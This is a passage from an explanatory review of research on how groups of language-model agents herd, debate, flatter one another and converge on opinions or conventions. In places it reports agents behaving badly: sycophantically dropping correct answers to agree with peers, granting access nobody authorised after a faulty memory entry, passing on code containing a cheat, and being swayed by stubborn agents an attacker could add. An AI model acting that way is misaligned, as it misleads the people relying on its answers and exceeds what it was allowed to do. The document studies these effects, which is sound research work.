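When signals are 70% reliable, a model's own signal outweighs one adviser but not two, so these agents should start to herd at about the point the theory predicts. At 55% reliability, one adviser outweighs the model's own signal. When the evidence was exactly balanced, the models sided with their own signal only 40% of the time at this level, compared with 61% at 70% reliability. A second agent would therefore often copy the first, and the sequence could depend on a single signal that is barely better than a guess. Each of the three reliability levels was tested on a different subject (law, medicine or investment), so the subject may explain part of the difference.

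At 70% reliability, these models gave two advisers more weight than their own signal, yet Hansen and Lee's traders hardly ever followed a lead of two. A likely reason is that the traders had to infer that a purchase revealed a favourable signal, while the prompt stated the advisers' reliability. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar weakness when it reran published experiments on models. In every experiment but one, at least one model reproduced all the human results. The exception was a study in which customers had to infer a product's quality from the queue for it. The simulated customers who knew the quality may also be at fault, since the queue was informative only if their decisions made it so.

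Even when models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, they make systematic errors. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant's guilt from several pieces of evidence. The order should not have mattered, but the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Arghal and colleagues found that model agents deciding whether to buy a car overreacted to private signals that contradicted their existing belief. Such agents need a longer run of identical choices before they join a cascade. In a 2010 analysis of many experiments, cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), people also followed their own signals more often than was best for them.

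Less evidence supports the assumption about copies. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, the advisers' stated reliability applied to judgments made without other information, so there were no copies to discount. Soffer and colleagues found that models yield more readily to their own model family, which suggests that they would discount copies too little.

### How a weak claim gains confidence

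Agents that pass on text instead of bare choices can express doubt, but later agents easily drop it. Suppose agent A writes in the shop's log that the fault "might be time zones, not checked". B summarises this as "A traced the fault to time zones", and C then reports that two agents have identified the cause. The claim now looks well supported, although nobody has tested it. Reid and colleagues describe this as a consensus that "grows stronger with each step down the chain", even though no agent was confident at the start.

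Actions can also add false support. In an invented example from the same authors, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent orders materials to match. A production-planning agent then receives both the forecast and a confirmation that materials are on their way. Both come from the same misreading, though they look like two separate pieces of evidence for high demand.

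A single agent's memory can also have this effect. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested memory systems that extract "facts" from conversations and store them for later use. The systems turned casual, hedged remarks into confident, dated statements. On all five models tested, a single wrong entry carried through every later step. In one case, an agent granted access that nobody had authorised. Such errors can arise without an attacker, for example when a remark was once true but its correction never reached the memory.

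Errors become harder to catch as agents pass them on. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each agent received only the previous agent's text, without sources or confidence levels. An agent could use an invented figure to calculate a result such as "an 8.3% YoY increase", and a checker would then have to reconstruct the original number to find the error. The chance that an invented claim would escape detection rose from 24.6% to 89.3% over successive handovers. A check at the end of the chain reduced the share of invented claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%. Agents can pass on code that contains a cheat in the same way.

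Later agents can also turn an earlier agent's doubt into confidence in the opposite conclusion. In the application experiments from *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, an early agent's phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" led later agents to infer a hidden risk. Rejections rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data.

### Passing on reasons as well as choices

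In the cascade model, agents could prevent the lock-in by writing down their signals. The third agent would record that it chose A but that its own signal pointed to B, and the next agent could count signals instead of guessing at them. Agents late in a long line would almost never be wrong. Collecting every answer before any agent sees another's would also preserve the evidence.

An ordinary explanation may not reveal an agent's private evidence, because agents usually explain a choice by defending it. If the third agent lists arguments for A and leaves out its own signal against A, that evidence is still lost, and the next agent has more reason to choose A too.

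In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) tested how other agents' reasons affect the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The model answered questions, saw other agents' answers and could then revise its own, so this was not a true sequence of choices made in turn. On factual questions, it changed its answer 30% of the time when the others gave reasons and 21% to 22% of the time when they did not. With reasons, switching was also less closely linked to the number of agents on each side, which suggests that the arguments influenced the model more and the number of agents influenced it less.

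Sharing reasons can help if the arguments are good. In groups of five, Cho and colleagues tried to make the other agents' answers more persuasive by including reasons, describing those agents as having graduate degrees, and listing disagreeing answers first. The share of contentious questions on which all five agents agreed on the right answer rose from 18% to 29%. The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from the reasons.

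The reasons an agent gives can also entrench an error. The position paper on applications argues that more capable models write authoritative-sounding justifications, which makes it harder for later agents to disagree. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines why errors persist through a single handover even when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them. It also cites research showing that a message with a wrong answer can still contain useful intermediate steps, so discarding the whole message would lose evidence.

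## Sycophancy between agents in debates

Sycophancy between agents occurs when one agent agrees with another's view because the other holds it, without new evidence for it. Unlike conformity, it doesn't require a majority. Suppose that in the shop example A alone writes "I think it's time zones" and gives no reason. B is being sycophantic if it then drops its correct suspicion of public holidays and replies that A is right.

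The exposure test can measure this if B sees the same evidence in both conditions and only A's stated view varies. If A is usually right, it is reasonable for B to move somewhat towards A's view, so only movement beyond that counts as sycophancy.

Researchers first studied sycophancy towards human users, but it also appears when another model plays the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that models gave sycophantic answers two to three times as often under sustained argument from a simulated user as they did under direct questioning. Some of this may be ordinary persuasion, though, because sustained argument includes reasons for a view as well as the view itself.

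*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) treats sycophancy and its opposite, an agent's preference for its own answers, as a single "identity bias", because both depend on who gave an answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that in three models, the same text influenced an agent substantially differently when the prompt attributed it to that agent instead of to another.

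### The original debate method

Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, compared it to solving an exam problem in two ways, or checking a biography against several sources. They hoped that agents would find each other's mistakes and drop claims on which they disagreed. The procedure has three steps:

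1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, and writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds. In most later studies, a majority vote then settles any remaining disagreement.

In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other's solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it wrote that it had reviewed the solutions and agreed on 595. That message contains no calculation, so we can't tell from it whether the agent found its mistake or simply gave in.

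Du and colleagues had three copies of an early ChatGPT model debate each other. On arithmetic problems, debate reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On 100 school maths problems, debate reached 85%, the vote 81% and the single agent 77%, so the advantage over voting there could be due to chance. Debate also used more model calls than the vote. In some debates, all the agents started out wrong and ended up right, which a vote cannot achieve.

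The same paper already described the agents as "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Some groups also settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debate in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They tried ten combinations on three sets of questions and compared a vote before the discussion with a vote after two rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The largest loss was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the other differences were only a point or two, within the margin of error.

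Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

The type of question also mattered. Debate reduced accuracy for all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but raised it for six of the ten on school maths. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include both "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can argue for either, and another agent has little it can check, whereas it can redo the calculation in a maths problem.

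Wynn and colleagues tested whether sycophancy was why agents gave up right answers. They told the agents that each correct answer would earn a payoff and that their goal was to maximise it. Agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This is only weak evidence against sycophancy, because a promised payoff may have little effect on a model that never receives it. The usual debate prompt also tells agents to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to give an updated answer, so some changes may come from following instructions. The experiment also had no comparison run in which agents reconsidered their answers alone.

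### Measuring sycophancy

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. Since nobody can observe a preference for harmony, they use three indirect measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right. It is the share of these on which they fail to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer.
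- The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score is a rating from 0 to 100, given by another model (GPT-5-mini), of how far an agent echoes others instead of reasoning independently.

In one study, two or three agents debated for five rounds, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On CommonsenseQA, the collapse rate was 86% for two Llama agents and 49% for three. The name "collapse rate" is misleading because the measure also counts disagreements that never end. For example, if two agents adopted each other's answers at the same time, they would still disagree, but this would count as a collapse.

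Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate correlated at 0.902. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents often lose right answers by echoing others. But the rating model was told to look for, among other things, agents that changed their answers to match others, so the two measures partly count the same events. The correlation also doesn't show that echoing caused the errors.

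Three Qwen agents debating each other scored 72.1% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 66.5% for a single agent. Yao and colleagues did not report the score when three agents vote without discussion, so the gain might have come from having three answers instead of from the debate.

### Agreeable and contrary roles

Yao and colleagues also wrote eight role descriptions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if that makes it less accurate. They tried every combination of these roles in two-agent debates. When two Qwen agents debated CommonsenseQA questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and was lowest when both were peacemakers. The roles had a larger effect on the harder MMLU questions, where accuracy differed by 5.9 points between the best and worst role combinations for a Llama and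 a Qwen agent.

"Peacemaker or Troublemaker" recommends mixing agreeable agents (peacemakers) with contrary ones (troublemakers). The evidence against pairing two peacemakers is fairly consistent, but the evidence for a mixture is weaker. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers got the best result. Picking the best of 45 or 81 combinations after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the chosen combination's advantage.

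A role can change how agreeable an agent sounds without changing its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested this with newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 questions about political and social issues. Before each reply, an agent was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet their final choice matched their initial one in at least 92% of comparisons in every group.

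Counting agreeable phrases would therefore greatly overstate how often these agents changed sides. Holding their positions was not necessarily good, since the questions had no right answer and an agent that never changes its mind also ignores good arguments.

### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked in *Debate or Vote* how much of the benefit of debate comes simply from having several agents. They gave five copies of a model questions from seven tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without discussion 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate beat voting on some tests, including CommonsenseQA with Qwen, where two rounds of debate scored 85.7% and the vote scored 83.0%.

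They explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent it saw give that answer.

Suppose an agent's total weight is W and the right answer's share of it is p. The agent then reads n answers, each of which is right with average probability p. The expected new share is:

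(pW + pn) ÷ (W + n) = p

The share is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value is the same after the round as before it. Individual debates can still move towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average. The formula assumes that an agent is as likely to be right as the agents it reads are on average. Choi and colleagues extend the result to groups whose members differ by averaging over the whole group.

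A simpler case shows why this favours a vote. Take five agents, three of them right and two wrong. At each step, one agent chosen at random copies the answer of another chosen at random. The number of right agents rises if a wrong agent copies a right one, and falls if a right agent copies a wrong one:

P(rises) = 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3

P(falls) = 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3

The expected number of correct agents therefore stays at three. The copying eventually leaves all five right or all five wrong, so for the average to stay at three, they must all end up right with probability 3/5. A majority vote at the start would have been correct, but after the discussion there is a 40% chance that all five are wrong.

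By the same reasoning, debate can do better than a vote when the initial majority is wrong. If only two of the five agents are right, a vote fails, but random copying until everyone agrees still succeeds with probability 2/5. Voting does better overall if each agent is more likely to be right than wrong. With two possible answers and five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, a vote is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for copying.

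### What changes when agents can check arguments

The result depends on right answers being no more persuasive than wrong ones. That assumption fails if agents can check each other's arguments and reject at least some of the bad ones. In the five-agent example, if a wrong agent reading a right answer is twice as likely to switch as a right agent reading a wrong one, and three agents start out right, the chance that all five end up right rises from 60% to 90%. If only two start out right, the chance is still 77%, although a majority vote would have overruled them. But if wrong answers are twice as persuasive as right ones, perhaps because they sound more confident, the chance is only 23% even when three agents start out right.

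Several papers have proved versions of this for the model of Choi and colleagues. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the expected share of the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers tend to be right more often. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents trained so that their private critique of the discussion favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Hu and others that a response that strongly fits the truth makes the next round more accurate. That theorem doesn't contradict the neutral result, because the two rest on different assumptions.

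Choi and colleagues estimated how much a debate could gain by preventing agents from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the score from voting. The method needs the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. It also overstates what checking could achieve, because an agent that guesses again each round keeps its first correct guess.

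Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether models respond to the quality of an argument. They took reasoning that supported either a right or a wrong answer, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the lengths of the texts. They then showed the texts to Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B on two sets of questions. In all four combinations of model and question set, the model favoured the right answer more after reading the sound reasoning. Sycophancy can't easily explain this, because the texts no longer stated a view to agree with.

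In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. This result is weaker evidence that agents check what they are told, because a sycophantic agent would have improved too.

Zhao and colleagues also found that discussion improved accuracy in actual debates. A procedure for choosing a final answer was right 76.5% of the time when they applied it to the agents' initial answers, and 78.5% when they applied it after three rounds. But debate gave the older Qwen2.5-3B almost no gain over voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved. This would be expected if Qwen3-4B is better at judging arguments.

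The comparison between debate and voting with similar amounts of computing is less convincing. Ordinary debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% across eight tests, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. But 2.5 of those 3.2 points came from one test of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%.

### Gains and losses in recent debates

An average score can hide how often debate corrects answers and how often it makes them wrong. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) therefore counts these two changes in the majority answer separately. Each debate had three copies of one model and lasted three rounds. In 6,525 debates using small open-weight models, the majority changed from right to wrong 251 times and from wrong to right 804 times, which raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points.

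Models differed greatly in how often their groups lost a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Sonnet's groups lost 2.2% of their correct majorities and Llama's lost 8.5%. The average for six Qwen models was 25%. How often a model revises its answers is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy unless one also knows whether the revisions were improvements.

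Some of the apparent corrections may only be ties that the debate settled. When three agents gave three different answers, Li and colleagues chose between them alphabetically, so settling the tie could look like correcting a wrong majority. In a later experiment they counted ties separately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at medium reasoning effort, had 48 more right answers out of 2,000 after debate. Debate corrected 49 wrong majorities and turned 33 right ones wrong, a net gain of 16. The other 32 came from changes involving ties.

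In a control for the same experiment, each agent reconsidered using only its own earlier answer. Across 12 settings, the control was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties instead earned the expected score of a random choice, the control ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Much of the benefit of reading other agents' answers therefore came from having fewer ties. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that agents correcting themselves in isolation did better than unguided debate among copies of one model.

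Batra and colleagues used a similar control with three small models, including Qwen3.5-9B. When an agent was going to change its answer, they made it answer right after reading the others' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. For Qwen, this early answer matched the eventual one in 65% of the changes made during debate, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. The explanation an agent writes for changing its mind may therefore come too late to have caused the change.

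A model can process an argument while reading it, so an early decision is not necessarily sycophantic. Batra and colleagues found that the reasoning in another agent's message had more influence than the answer did. This suggests that agents were responding to more than the stated view, though they may not have judged the reasoning well.

Debate improved accuracy over a vote among independent agents by about one percentage point in two of the models and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. It also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with agents that reconsidered alone. In debates of up to twelve rounds, the agents' errors became so correlated that three agents provided roughly as much independent evidence as one.

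## Opinion convergence in large populations

Opinion convergence is the movement of a population's opinions towards one position as its agents interact. Most debates involve a few agents and end after a few rounds, but when dozens or thousands of agents keep reading each other's opinions and updating their own, a tendency too small to notice in a single exchange can determine which position the population reaches.

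### How small drifts add up

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured such tendencies in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model was given a chat history in which it had stated, for example, 35% confidence in a claim. It then read that a peer was 80% confident and gave its own confidence again. If two agents move towards each other by equal amounts, their average stays the same. Here the pair's average shifted by 7 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. For the smallest model, it rose by 23 points on true claims and 25 on false ones, so that model was agreeing with its peer regardless of whether the claim was true.

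A drift like this accumulates. If each round raises a population's average confidence by one percentage point, a population that starts at 40% reaches 70% after 30 rounds and one that starts at 20% reaches it after 50, so the starting point affects only how long it takes.

Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. With four of the eight models, the populations ended up confident in false claims. Small groups of live agents behaved similarly. After eight rounds, groups of twelve Qwen2.5-7B agents were on average 73% confident in false claims, compared with 14% for groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents.

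A model's average drift does not always predict the outcome. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drift on false claims was slightly downward averaged over all combinations of starting confidence, yet 83% of its simulated populations came to believe them. The drift depends on the opinions already present, so predicting the outcome requires knowing how an agent responds at every stage of the process.

### Majority pull and a model's own leaning

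De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how agents choosing between two opinions respond to the opinions of others in their group. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from "gun control" versus "gun rights" to "pizza" versus "pasta". A group usually had 50 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents with their current opinions. It then prompted the agent to reply with the opinion it wanted to support, without mentioning any reward for agreeing.

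The state of a group is a single number, m, which is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. With 30 agents on A and 20 on B, m is 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses A is then approximately:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent ignores the group and picks at random, and at a high β it nearly always joins the larger side. The number h is the model's own leaning. A positive h favours A, and affects the agent's choice as much as shifting the group's split by h towards A.

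This formula fitted almost all the models and opinion pairs well. The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with an outside magnetic field. Researchers can therefore use the mathematics of that model, but the resemblance does little to explain why agents follow majorities. The formula is also an ordinary logistic curve, which statisticians fit to all kinds of choices between two options.

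### When a group gets stuck

To see where a group will settle, count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice of an updating agent is then P − (1 − P), which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. If this is higher than m, the group tends to move towards A, and if it is lower, towards B. The group stops moving where the two are equal:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If β is 1 or less, the equation has only one solution, and the group always ends up on the side the model leans towards. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak, there are three solutions. If the model leans towards A, the highest solution is a stable state in which most agents support A. The lowest is the trapped state, which is also stable, but most agents there support B because the pull of the existing majority outweighs the leaning. The middle solution is a tipping point, and a group on either side moves away from it.

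A stronger leaning brings the trapped state and the tipping point closer together, until they merge and disappear. At that moment, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope as well as the same value. The line has a slope of 1. The curve has a slope of β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which equals β(1 − m²) because the tanh term equals m. Therefore:

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

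The negative root is the relevant one because the trapped group supports B. Solving the equation for h, with artanh as the inverse of tanh, gives h = (1/β)·artanh(m) − m. Inserting the value of m gives the boundary:

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β)

The bars around h mean the same limit applies to a leaning in either direction. A group can be trapped only if its leaning is weaker than that limit.

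### A worked example

Suppose the online shop now has 50 agents, and each has to choose between two libraries (packages of ready-made code) for handling dates. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the model leans slightly towards library A, and an updating agent picks A 60% of the time when the group is evenly split. If the group starts evenly split and agents keep updating, it typically ends up with about 99% of them on A.

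The result can be very different if most agents start with B. At β = 2, the square root in the boundary formula is about 0.71 and its artanh is about 0.88. Dividing the artanh by β gives 0.44, so the limit is 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27. The leaning of 0.1 is below this limit, so a trapped state exists. It is at m ≈ −0.93, with about 48 of the 50 agents on B. The tipping point is at m ≈ −0.20, with 30 agents on B and 20 on A.

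When 32 agents hold B and 18 hold A, an updating agent picks A 33% of the time. This is less than A's current share of 36%, so A's share shrinks. When 28 agents hold B and 22 hold A, an updating agent picks A 48% of the time. This is more than A's current share of 44%, so the group moves back towards A, the option it leans towards.

Random choices could eventually carry a trapped group across the tipping point, but this would take much longer in larger groups. It would take a few hundred rounds on average with 20 agents and tens of thousands with 50, where a round is one update per agent.

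### How often groups can be trapped

De Marzo and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. Gemma 3 27B leaned towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 45 did, almost every group stayed with it. The same model had no trapped state when the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and groups switched to renewable energy even when a large majority started with fossil fuels.

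More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting groups with 95% of the agents opposed to the model's leaning, using 20 random opinion pairs for each of the nine models. Groups within the boundary mostly stayed opposed to the leaning, and those outside it returned to the leaning.

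These shares depend on which opinion pairs the researchers chose. They are not the probability that a group goes against its leaning, because a group gets trapped only if something first puts it on the wrong side of the tipping point. Five wordings of the prompt all produced the same S-shaped curve, but some changed β and h enough to move a pair across the boundary.

Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. More accurate models gave up fewer right answers in the conformity experiments, but knowing the right answer can protect an agent only when one exists, and most of the pairs here are matters of opinion.

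### Temporary stubborn agents

Adding stubborn agents, which always state the same opinion, can push a group past its tipping point by changing the list that the regular agents read. If there are z stubborn agents supporting B for every regular agent, the regular agents see a split of (m − z) ÷ (1 + z) instead of m.

In the library example, it would take about 15 stubborn supporters of B to push the 50 regular agents from A to B. This estimate ignores random fluctuations, which could tip the group with fewer. The group would stay on B after the stubborn agents left. Bringing it back would take only about 6 stubborn supporters of A, because the model leans toward A.

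De Marzo and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. When they added 35 stubborn agents supporting "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, the group switched to that position and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. On the energy question, which lay outside the boundary, they added 225 stubborn agents against renewable energy. The group returned to its original opinion after those agents were removed.

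They also gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group's opinion could differ depending on which side had them earlier, an effect known as hysteresis. The researchers describe this as a collective memory, although only the agents' current opinions are stored. The groups had just 50 update steps to settle at each level, so part of the difference may reflect slow adjustment. The test in which the stubborn agents left is stronger evidence of the effect.

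De Marzo and colleagues report that for some opinion pairs, fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough. An attacker might not need to add that many, because agents respond to the list they are shown, so a small minority that posts more often than the rest could look like a majority.

In Dhayalkar's simulations, stubborn agents making up 10% of the population shifted its average confidence by at most 15 percentage points, but often prevented the others from agreeing. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because Dhayalkar's agents met one random neighbour at a time instead of seeing the whole group, and 10% would also be too few to tip the group in the library example.

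### How naming conventions form

Agents can also converge without seeing the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game, a standard model of how a shared vocabulary arises. At each step, two random agents each choose a letter of the alphabet as a name. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions, but no mention that the agent belongs to a larger population.

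Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from settled on a single letter with all four models tested. With three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The prompt cast the model as an observer predicting a player's next move, so these conventions may partly reflect how the model expects people to play.

All the letters were equally good, but populations settled on some much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. On its first move, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so the second move was also close to even.

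A difference appeared on the third move, when agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Across all histories, the share of agents choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then saw M succeed more often, which made them even more likely to choose it.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias arising among unbiased individuals. The individual agents are unbiased when their memory is empty, but a single agent already responds asymmetrically to certain histories, and interaction makes those histories common. A researcher could therefore detect this asymmetry in a single agent by giving it invented histories.

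### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then introduced agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. They cite a similar experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%.

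The threshold was lower when the minority promoted the letter that would usually have won anyway. With Llama 3.1 70B, a group that started with the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any outside agents. In the majority-and-leaning model, this happens when the leaning is too strong for a trapped state to exist.

The 2% figure comes from a narrow setup. It represents a single agent in a group of 48, and these agents remembered three interactions instead of five. A new letter fills a shorter memory faster, so the models' thresholds are not directly comparable.

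### Two effects of group size

Larger groups make the winning convention more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, played the naming game with pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his", in groups of different sizes. To simulate thousands of agents, they recorded how likely a single agent was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five interactions (1,365 histories). They then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities instead of running the model each time, and confirmed that the results closely matched those from groups of live agents.

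In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one where none existed, or reverse it. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Groups built on Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those built on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents had nearly identical preferences.

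The probability that groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the more successful word of one pair rose as follows:

| Number of agents | Probability of the more successful word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

A few lucky matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but such accidents average out in a large one. Even a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their histories then decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree.

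A test with ten agents might therefore miss a bias that appears in a group of a thousand. In a press release from City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the researchers argue that no amount of single-agent testing would reveal such outcomes. That claim seems too strong, because they predicted the groups' behavior from single-agent responses. Testing an agent only with an empty memory would miss the effect, but testing it with many different histories and then simulating the interactions can reveal it.

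Unanimity can also become harder to reach in larger groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) used the same procedure as the later experiments on opinion pairs, but with two arbitrary options and no leaning (h = 0). If everyone agrees, the formula gives an updating agent a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other option, so a group of N agents will have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

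For most models in that study, β also fell as the group grew. The largest group that could readily reach unanimity had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. De Marzo cautions in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that such agreement is only a basic ingredient of cooperation, and that the agents have not shown they can work together on complex tasks.

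The 2026 experiments showed a different pattern in three newer models, with β staying about the same or rising slightly between 20 and 500 agents while the leaning became weaker. If that holds more widely, large groups of newer models would be easier to trap in the opinion they lean against. The difference may be due to the models, but neither study tested the cause.

### When a population mixes models

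Real systems often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested which model's choice spreads in these mixtures. They put eight agents from each of three models in a naming game with meaningless five-letter labels. Each agent's memory started filled with its own model's label. At each step, one agent stated a label, and another added it to its memory of the last 20 labels.

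In all seven model families, the label of the most capable model won most often. In groups with two models and two labels, the larger Claude 5 model's label won 81% of the time and the larger GPT-5 model's label won 67% of the time. When three models of similar size from different families competed, no model's label clearly dominated.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model amplifies the majority in its own memory. If 60% of an agent's remembered labels are its own, a model that matched that share would repeat its label 60% of the time. A model that amplifies the majority might repeat it 80% of the time, and so spread its label faster than it adopts others. Following the majority can therefore make an agent influential if its memory starts with a majority for its own position. The result may not apply to agents that start without such a majority.

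### Bare opinions and real discussions

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 experiments differed from most working agents in ways that probably increased conformity. They saw only a list of opinions, with no reasons or evidence. They had no memory and could not see their own previous choice. The researchers also turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum in models that offered it. Limiting information and limiting reasoning both made models give in more often in the conformity experiments. With nothing else in the prompt to go on, the models may have interpreted the task as following the list.

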